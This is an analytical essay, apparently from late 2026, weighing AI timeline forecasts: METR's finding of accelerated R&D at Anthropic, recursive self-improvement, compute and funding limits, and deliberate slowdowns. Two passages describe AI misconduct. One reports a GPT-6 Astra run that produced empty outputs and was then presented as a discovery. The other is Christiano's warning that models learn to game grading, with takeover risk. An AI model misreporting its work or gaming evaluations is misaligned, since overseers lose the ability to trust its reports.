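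None of METR's tasks involves physical work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a kind of work has a horizon a thousand times shorter than software's but improves at the same rate, it would need ten more doublings to reach software's current level. That would take three and a half years at 129 days per doubling, or nearly six years at seven months. Robots may improve more slowly because they have to be built and tested in the physical world, so AI could be able to do a work-year of programming well before high-level machine intelligence arrives.

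## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The dates based on time horizons assume that AI keeps improving at a steady pace. But AI now does some of the research that improves AI, so the pace could rise. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Five days later, the AI Futures Project forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If both are right, a 2039 date for transformative AI is hard to defend. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and the forecast depends heavily on it.

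### When the loop accelerates

Recursive self-improvement can work through software alone. AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run a more capable AI or more copies of it. That AI then does more of the next round of research. This loop doesn't require new chip factories, so in principle it could run fast.

The obstacle is that good ideas get harder to find. For the loop to accelerate, each doubling of total research effort to date must more than double software efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. If a doubling of effort yields two doublings of efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers share that work, so it takes about 30% less time. If a doubling of effort yields only half a doubling of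 efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much work as the one before, so even with twice as many researchers it takes twice as long.

In each row of this table, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months:

| Efficiency doublings per doubling of effort | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.3 years |
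| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17 months | 20.2 months | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The doublings come faster and faster if the value is above 1, until something such as a shortage of computing power limits them, and they slow down if it is below 1. The rows for 1.2 and 0.8 describe very different futures, but after two doublings they are less than four months apart, so a year or two of noisy data couldn't show which is closer to the truth.

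Researchers haven't established the real number. In July 2026, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on the economics of the loop and whether its feedback could sustain itself. A measured speedup in progress isn't enough to tell, because AI adds to people's work when it first becomes useful, which speeds up progress even if the number is below 1. Software would also keep improving without a self-sustaining loop, because companies keep adding staff and chips.

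### Faster researchers and slower experiments

The calculation above ignores the computing power that experiments need. Suppose a researcher spends ten weeks on a project, five writing code and studying results and five waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast, the five weeks of work shrink to about three days, but the project still takes 5.4 weeks, so it finishes only 1.8 times as fast. Because the experiments still take five weeks, speeding up the researcher can at most double the pace.

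Researchers can run several projects at once, but the projects compete for the same chips. When the chips are already busy, extra ideas help only if researchers choose better experiments or make them smaller. They have some room to do this. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

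Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the amount of code Anthropic's researchers write to estimate how much faster they had become. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Their research output may have grown less than that, since coding is only part of the job. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output more than doubled in all of Kwa's economic models.

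Two simple cases show why. If 1% more code produces a third of a percent more research, eight times as much code doubles research output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Suppose instead that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and that each used to take half of a researcher's time. As a reader of Kwa's note pointed out, even if coding took no time, the output of code could then only double. An eightfold rise doesn't fit that case unless much of the new code is padding or waste. Kwa's conclusion therefore depends heavily on an assumption about the quality of the code, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

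Overall progress also comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do little to speed up. Lifland and colleagues therefore consider a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of AI progress much more important than a 1.7-fold increase in employees' productivity.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far about whether AI has started to speed up its own development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and the amount of code that employees produced. They didn't try the unreleased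 models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

The main measure that METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how it works. Anthropic combines results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on one scale. A model needn't take every benchmark to get a score. The analyst then fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a break and one after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 after it, the ratio would be 1.9.

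METR's main analysis gave exactly that ratio, with a break in October 2025. In a year, Anthropic had made about as much progress as it previously made in two. Other ways of estimating the pace gave different results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
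| AECI, with other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |

The 95% range is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is not real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

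The newest unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October, and their scores make that harder to believe. METR based its conclusion on more than the index. Most of the project's staff, but not all, agreed with it.

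### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that number substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share.

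For now, AI mainly assists people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. AI that could do the whole job would matter more to the feedback loop, because the workforce could then grow as fast as the company can run copies of the AI, instead of being limited by the number of people.

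Employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought. But employees could be 12 times as productive even if the company's pace only doubled. In the ten-week project above, a researcher who worked 12 times as fast completed the project only 1.8 times as fast.

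METR has good reason to distrust people's sense of their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results of METR's 2025 experiment, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers thought that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

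Those programmers used the far weaker AI of early 2025. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment, it concluded that AI tools were probably helping, but it couldn't measure by how much. The measured speedup among newly recruited programmers was about 4%, and the uncertainty range included zero. But the true speedup could be much larger among the people and tasks that dropped out of the experiment. A controlled test with Anthropic's researchers would be more informative than any poll, though The Decoder notes that one is hard to organise.

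Anthropic seems to have been close to METR's view by the summer. In its public August report, it said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. It said publicly that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

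### From AI 2027 to 2027 again

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates later and then earlier since it published *AI 2027*:

| Forecast made | What it predicted |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027; Kokotajlo's median was 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding three to five years later than in the *AI 2027* model |
| April 2026 | Earlier dates than in December |
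| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates again; Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A SAR is likely in 2027 |

These forecasts don't all refer to the same milestone, and the forecasters never fully agreed. The research firm FutureSearch, which helped with the original forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did, according to a page copied by Longterm Wiki.

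The AI Futures Project gave one main reason for its later dates in December. Its new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. METR's finding contradicts that assumption. Lifland and colleagues estimate that it implies a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress due to AI alone, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. (The figure is close to 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74, which is AI's 80% share of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.)

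In November, all the forecasters in the group expected a SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. This definition is more demanding than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which the median expert expected to be met around 2050.

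### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

The group's model simulates how AI automates coding and then research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. As AI takes over more of the work, progress speeds up and the next stage comes sooner. The size of these effects is uncertain, so the model produces many possible futures from different assumptions. In November, the group kept only the futures in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The median date for a SAR in those futures was February 2027. The median was later when the group also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than in most of the selected futures.

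The group compared this result with several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point of AI ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
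| Tom Davidson's simple model of the software loop | Some time in 2027 |

The forecast for research taste accounts for the recent faster pace but not for any further acceleration, so it could be too late. The forecast based on employees' estimates could be too late for the same reason, or too early if employees exaggerate. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if the software loop can sustain itself, and nobody has settled whether it can.

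Most of these dates fall within about a year of each other, but they aren't independent, because nearly all use information about Anthropic over roughly the same period. If the company's recent progress was unusual, or if the index exaggerates it, most of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7-fold or more by November. Such a surprising result suggests that the model was wrong, but it is also a reason to doubt the measurement. METR's range for the total acceleration goes down to 1.3, so someone who trusted the August model should expect the true figure to be somewhat lower than 1.7. The group investigated why the model had failed and couldn't reach a firm conclusion, so the futures that survive the filter come from a model that may have the wrong structure. The group also published the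 update in a hurry and warned that it might contain errors.

The forecast is earlier than OpenAI's goal. OpenAI announced in September that it had achieved an automated research intern, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express quotes its aim as a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". That test is vague, and a system could pass it well before a company would choose it over the best human researchers. A company's target also isn't a neutral forecast. Still, it would be surprising if outsiders knew that OpenAI's researchers were being too cautious.

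Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who pioneered training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. His warning implies a substantial chance that AI will be able to take over by late 2029, and a takeover would transform society by any definition. But it doesn't give a median date for transformative AI, since a risk can be high at well under 50%.

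### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, and that one member of the METR team had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

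Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence still isn't public. METR's judgement should carry some weight because it controlled its own conclusions and criticised Anthropic's August report. But METR admits that the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have reached a different number.

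Anthropic is also only one company. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. The lower ratio for all developers fits this explanation. But recursive self-improvement would only have to start at one company, and the rising success rates of OpenAI's own agents suggest rapid improvement outside Anthropic too.

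The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that such tests may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also questions how well the results apply to more complex work. METR points out that the results could instead understate AI's effects, because the index has sometimes underestimated their growth outside the laboratory.

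Computing power will probably limit the speedup at some point. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view changed several times as it received more information. Twelve months would be nearly enough for the AI Futures Project's forecast to come true, but METR's finding doesn't cover the later years that matter for forecasts reaching into the 2030s.

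The most serious doubt is about AI's research judgement. In the median case of the filtered model, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the poor judgement AI showed in METR's tests and the Princeton experiment. The best internal models may be better than those outsiders can test, but METR saw what Anthropic's models contributed and didn't think they could yet make the most important contributions alone.

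AI could partly make up for poor judgement by trying many more ideas, as Anthropic's researchers now do with its help. This works when experiments are cheap and quick, but much less well for large training runs, because a company can afford only a few and must choose them well.

METR found more acceleration than some people expected. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected much either. Zvi thinks they should have expected this, because the laboratories had been reporting the same thing for months. But those reports came from companies with an interest in the answer, so it was sensible to wait for an outside investigation.

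### What a 2039 date requires

Suppose someone expects transformative AI in mid-2039 on the assumption that AI research continues at its pace from before October 2025. From December 2026, that leaves twelve and a half years of progress. A faster pace would shorten the wait:

| Pace from December 2026 | Same progress by |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the old pace | Spring 2038 |
| 1.4 times | Late 2035 |
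| 2 times | Early 2033 |
| 3 times | Early 2031 |
| 2 times at first, doubling every year | Spring 2029 |

The low end of METR's range of analyses barely moves the date, while the high end moves it by more than eight years. The table's figures are based on all the remaining progress being AI research, so they overstate the shift if part of the wait is for robots, new power stations or employers. A forecaster who had already allowed for some acceleration should also move the date by less.

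If nobody deliberately slows AI development, a date in the late 2030s can be right only if at least one of these claims is false:

- The faster pace is real, and it extends to open-ended research as well as well-specified tasks.
- It lasts until AI can take over AI research, instead of falling back as ideas or computing power run short.
- AI that can do AI research soon leads to AI that can do most other work, and society changes within a few years of that.

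METR's evidence bears mainly on the first part of the first claim. The other claims are mostly matters of judgement, and small differences in judgement have a large effect on the median. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives all three a 34% chance and could reasonably have a median in the late 2030s. At 80% each, the chance of all three is 51%, and the median falls in the early 2030s or sooner.

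## What could delay powerful AI until the late 2030s

If the main trends in AI continue, they lead to very capable systems by about 2030. A date near 2039 is right only if something delays AI developers by most of a decade. They could run short of money, chips or electricity, or their methods could fail to produce some ability that most jobs require. Governments could also slow the work on purpose, and a war or a financial crash could interrupt it.

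### Money

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion this year. They invested about $410 billion in 2025, so the growth rate is 80%. Some of the money goes to warehouses and other ordinary business, but AI is the main reason for the increase. At the same growth rate, the four companies would invest:

| Year | Investment |
|---|---|
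| 2026 | $0.74 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.4 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.9 trillion |

The figure for 2030 is more than 6% of the world's current annual output. The companies are already near the limit of what they can fund themselves. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that investment by these four and Oracle was about to exceed the cash their businesses generate. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

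They could still afford it if AI earned enough. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, estimates that frontier AI earns around $100 billion a year and that this revenue has at least tripled every year since 2022. Four more years of tripling would bring it to $8 trillion. But AI that earned that much would probably be doing a large share of the world's office work, so it would already be close to AGI. A lack of money would therefore delay AGI only if buyers were disappointed with AI before then.

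### Chips, power, people and data

Chips are a harder limit, because new factories take years to build however much money is available. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for phone chips, so it could make more AI chips by making fewer phone chips. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity, which leaves room for one more doubling. After that, TSMC will need new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

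80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. If chips also get 30% better each year, computing power would grow 1.56-fold a year (1.2 × 1.3). A tenfold increase would then take more than five years, compared with two and a half at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year.

Other inputs could run short too:

- **Memory.** All three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need have sold nearly everything they can produce, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* expects the shortage to last through 2027.
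- **Electricity.** At current chip sales, AI will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Ten times as many chips would need 40%. Developers could pay two or three times the usual price for power, since it is a small part of their costs, but they would still have to wait for power stations.
- **Researchers.** OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025. The same growth would give it 30,000 in 2029 and 300,000 in 2033. It would run out of suitable people well before then, unless AI could do their work.
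- **Text.** *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post written when GPT-4.5 was new, argues that developers will use up the natural text available for training this decade, just as growth in computing power slows. It suggests that matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT could then take 20 to 25 years.

The last of these worries has become less pressing. Developers now have a model attempt thousands of problems, then train the next model on the correct solutions. This can keep producing good data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The method works less well where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

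In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. A year later, its *AI in 2030* agreed that all the main trends could continue until then. Epoch AI's newer work covers the years after 2030 and is less optimistic.

Leading laboratories' computing power has been growing faster than the supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more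 than double its spending on AI every year, starting from roughly $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had already started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The slowdown could also start earlier, because bigger projects take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in September 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Investors want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next, so the delays add up. On this estimate, a company would first own a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2035 instead of 2030.

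There is little sign of a slowdown yet. The estimate started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* now reports that OpenAI's spending on computing power is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. The capacity of all the AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a slowdown in the latest figures, but they are too weak to distinguish a lasting slowdown from a lull before Nvidia's next chip.

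Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. Suppose the world spends the same amount on AI chips every year after 2027, computing power per dollar keeps rising 30% a year, and no chips wear out. Because most of the existing chips would be only a year or two old, total computing power would still nearly triple in two years and quadruple in three. That would be a large slowdown compared with the recent growth rate, which would produce about a 16-fold increase in three years.

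### Why the chance of AGI may peak before 2030

80,000 Hours concludes from these limits that developers will either reach AGI by about 2030 or see progress slow sharply. If AI can do AI research or earn trillions of dollars by then, it can overcome the shortages, but otherwise each further step will take longer. 80,000 Hours estimates that two years of progress at today's pace would take three to five years if only computing power grew more slowly, and five to seven if the number of researchers did too.

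A slowdown in progress after 2030 would make a forecast peak early and then tail off slowly. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2030, or 7.5% a year. Suppose also that progress slows to a third of its present pace from 2031, reducing the yearly chance to 2.5%. The median arrival date is then the end of 2038, eight years after the most likely period ends. Without the slowdown, the median would be in 2033. The Metaculus forecast similarly has a median well after its most likely years.

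In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. 80,000 Hours expects powerful AI somewhat sooner, giving roughly a 40% chance to transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that still gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It adds that these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

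The slowdown also stretches small disagreements into large ones. The next table shows when AGI arrives if it is a given number of years away at today's pace, counting from the end of 2026:

| Progress still needed | Pace halves after 2030 | Pace falls to a third after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | End of 2030 | End of 2030 |
| 5 years | End of 2032 | End of 2033 |
| 6 years | End of 2034 | End of 2036 |
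| 7 years | End of 2036 | End of 2039 |
| 8 years | End of 2038 | End of 2042 |
| 9 years | End of 2040 | End of 2045 |

A forecaster who thinks AGI needs seven more years of progress at today's pace could reasonably predict 2039, because limits on chips and money may slow that progress. A forecaster who thinks it needs only four can ignore those limits.

### Erdil's case for 2045

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, expects remote work to be fully automated around 2045. 80,000 Hours says his 2025 essay *The case for multidecade AI timelines* is probably the most influential argument against AGI arriving soon.

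Erdil argues that each set of major new abilities has so far required a huge increase in computing power. Remote work needs several abilities that AI still lacks, and developers can't afford that many more increases before their spending becomes a large share of world output. Erdil also doubts that AI can get around this limit by improving its own software, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

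In the table above, a 2045 date assumes that AI would need nine more years of progress at the present pace to do all remote work, and that progress will slow to a third of that pace. That is only about two years more progress than a 2039 date requires. Erdil's forecasts have also moved earlier since 2023, according to Ord.

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, mostly because of AI. This is evidence against Erdil's doubts about software, but it doesn't refute them, because the speedup could fade when experiments run short of chips. The number of missing abilities is harder to judge because nobody has a complete list.

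### What AI still does badly

Critics of present methods mostly expect AI to become superhuman at tasks that a computer can check and to stay poor at vague ones. Most office jobs contain a lot of vague work, such as deciding what to build or getting colleagues to agree. 80,000 Hours thinks this is the best case against AGI by 2030. In the scenario it describes, AI's revenue would level off once AI had automated every task that a computer can check. Free models would catch up with paid ones, profits would shrink, and investors would stop paying for larger training runs.

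Recent tests on real office work partly support the critics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models the kind of work that Epoch AI's employees do and graded it by the standards they apply to people. The best two models met 65% of the requirements, but none of their work would have passed without revision. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these empty runs as an important discovery about the models. Three weeks later, Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard either.

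Whole projects are even harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model does 15.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index as well as a paid professional did. The index is a set of real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leading model fully solved only 3% of a separate set of 91 long office tasks.

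But these low scores could rise quickly, because a project fails if any important part fails. If a project has 20 such parts and AI gets each one right 84% of the time, it completes 3% of projects. At 90% it completes 12%, and at 99% it completes 82%. The score on the Remote Labor Index has already risen from 2.5% at its release. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task from their test because AI now usually does it well enough at the first attempt, and Epoch AI has partly automated that task in its daily work.

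But this calculation treats every part of a project as equally hard and every mistake as independent. GPT-6 Astra's mistake in the experiment doesn't fit those assumptions, because the model didn't detect that something had gone wrong. A model with that weakness will spoil a long project even if it rarely makes a mistake on any single step. Longer projects also require higher reliability on each part. To complete 80% of projects with 1,000 parts, AI would have to get each part right 99.98% of the time, or learn to find and repair its own mistakes.

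Critics also often say that AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. A new employee improves over months by learning how a particular firm works, while a model largely starts each job afresh. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI won't be able to do most jobs until it can learn this way, and that getting there will take a bigger breakthrough than AI companies are used to. Even so, according to Ord, Patel's median estimate for when AI will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does was 2032.

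Results from 2026 partly address this problem by showing that AI can now learn something unfamiliar within a single session. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. Another model, Fable 5, finished a Pokémon game in 50 hours using only what was on the screen, whereas a model from early 2025 was terrible at Pokémon. Neither result shows that AI can learn over months, or remember what a client disliked about the last report.

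Sceptics have also changed their minds about much of this. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. A model got this right within months, and by 2025 LeCun expected AGI in "several years". In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy thought it would take a decade to make AI agents work, but two months later he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. People quote these reversals because they are striking, and nobody collects the cases in which a sceptic turned out to be right. Still, the reversals are a good reason not to add ten years to a forecast because of one thing AI can't do today.

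Ethan Mollick, who tests new models on a wide range of work, calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. By AGI, he means AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He points out that this definition leaves out most jobs, because they also involve other people and the physical world.

Robotics is further behind, and it matters even for science if researchers learn mainly by building and using things. It is improving quickly in simulation. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's best score on RoboDojo, a test in which AI controls a simulated two-armed robot, rose from 27.6% to 64.9% in one model generation. But scores in simulation may be a poor guide to when robots will be useful outside a laboratory.

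All this evidence fits a delay of several years better than one of several decades. Similarly, 80,000 Hours thinks these obstacles could delay AGI until the late 2030s, but that people will eventually overcome most of them.

### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei followed up September's call for a slowdown with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes laws that would make companies assess risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

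These measures would delay AGI by months or a few years at most. If companies produced a much stronger model every six months and research stopped completely during each wait, three years of progress would take between four and four and a half years. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could continue their research with older models.

Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped.

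Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The US is at most about a year ahead of China, so it couldn't slow down for that long alone without losing its lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

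In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the US and China agree to prevent runaway recursive self-improvement, and each can check that the other complies. The agreement delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict that it will happen.

Even under this plan, AI would transform society before 2039, several years before superintelligence arrived. According to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. To delay this transformation until 2039, governments would have to stop AI development at a much earlier stage.

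*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a possible treaty that would hold back superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until people could build it safely. The proposal lists several drawbacks. The US would give up its lead in AI, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. These are strong reasons for governments to refuse, at least until something frightens them.

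Most forecasts leave such an agreement out because they assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Even a modest chance of a strict treaty would change them considerably. For example, 80,000 Hours gives a 70% chance of transformative AI before 2036 if there is no major pause. Someone who accepts that estimate but also sees a 30% chance of a treaty that prevents transformative AI until the late 2030s should put the overall chance at 49%. Their median would move from the early 2030s to 2036 or later. With such a treaty, 2039 could be right even if the forecasts based on chips, task lengths and research speed were correct about the technology.

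### War and financial crashes

China could invade Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%. 80,000 Hours thinks an invasion would probably destroy most of the factories and cut off the supply of AI chips. Developers could keep using the chips they already had, and new factories in the US might restore some supply within a couple of years. A war could also make governments spend far more on AI to gain an advantage.

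Investors could also lose confidence, particularly now that technology companies can no longer pay for their data centres out of income. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a burst bubble might leave developers in 2031 with as little as a third of the computing power for training that they would otherwise have. They would need a little over a year to make up a shortfall that large if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, and about two and a half years if it grew 1.56-fold a year.

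Either shock would probably push a forecast of 2030 back to 2032 or 2033, well short of 2039. A 25% chance of a three-year delay adds only nine months on average. But a crash is more likely if AI turns out to be bad at the work that companies hoped to automate, so it would tend to come when progress was already slow. Forecasters who treat the risks as independent will therefore underestimate the chance of very late dates.

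## How long the economy takes to change once AI is capable

Even if none of these obstacles holds AI back, and in 2030 a company builds AI that can do nearly all office work, employers will still have to adopt it, reorganise around it, build what it needs and get permission to use it. If that takes nine years, AI will transform society in 2039.

Nine years would be quick by historical standards. But AI could speed up its own adoption by doing the work of the managers, engineers and lawyers who usually handle such changes. Economists disagree about how much. Published figures for economic growth with very capable AI range from about 3% a year to more than 15%.

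### From a capable model to a changed economy

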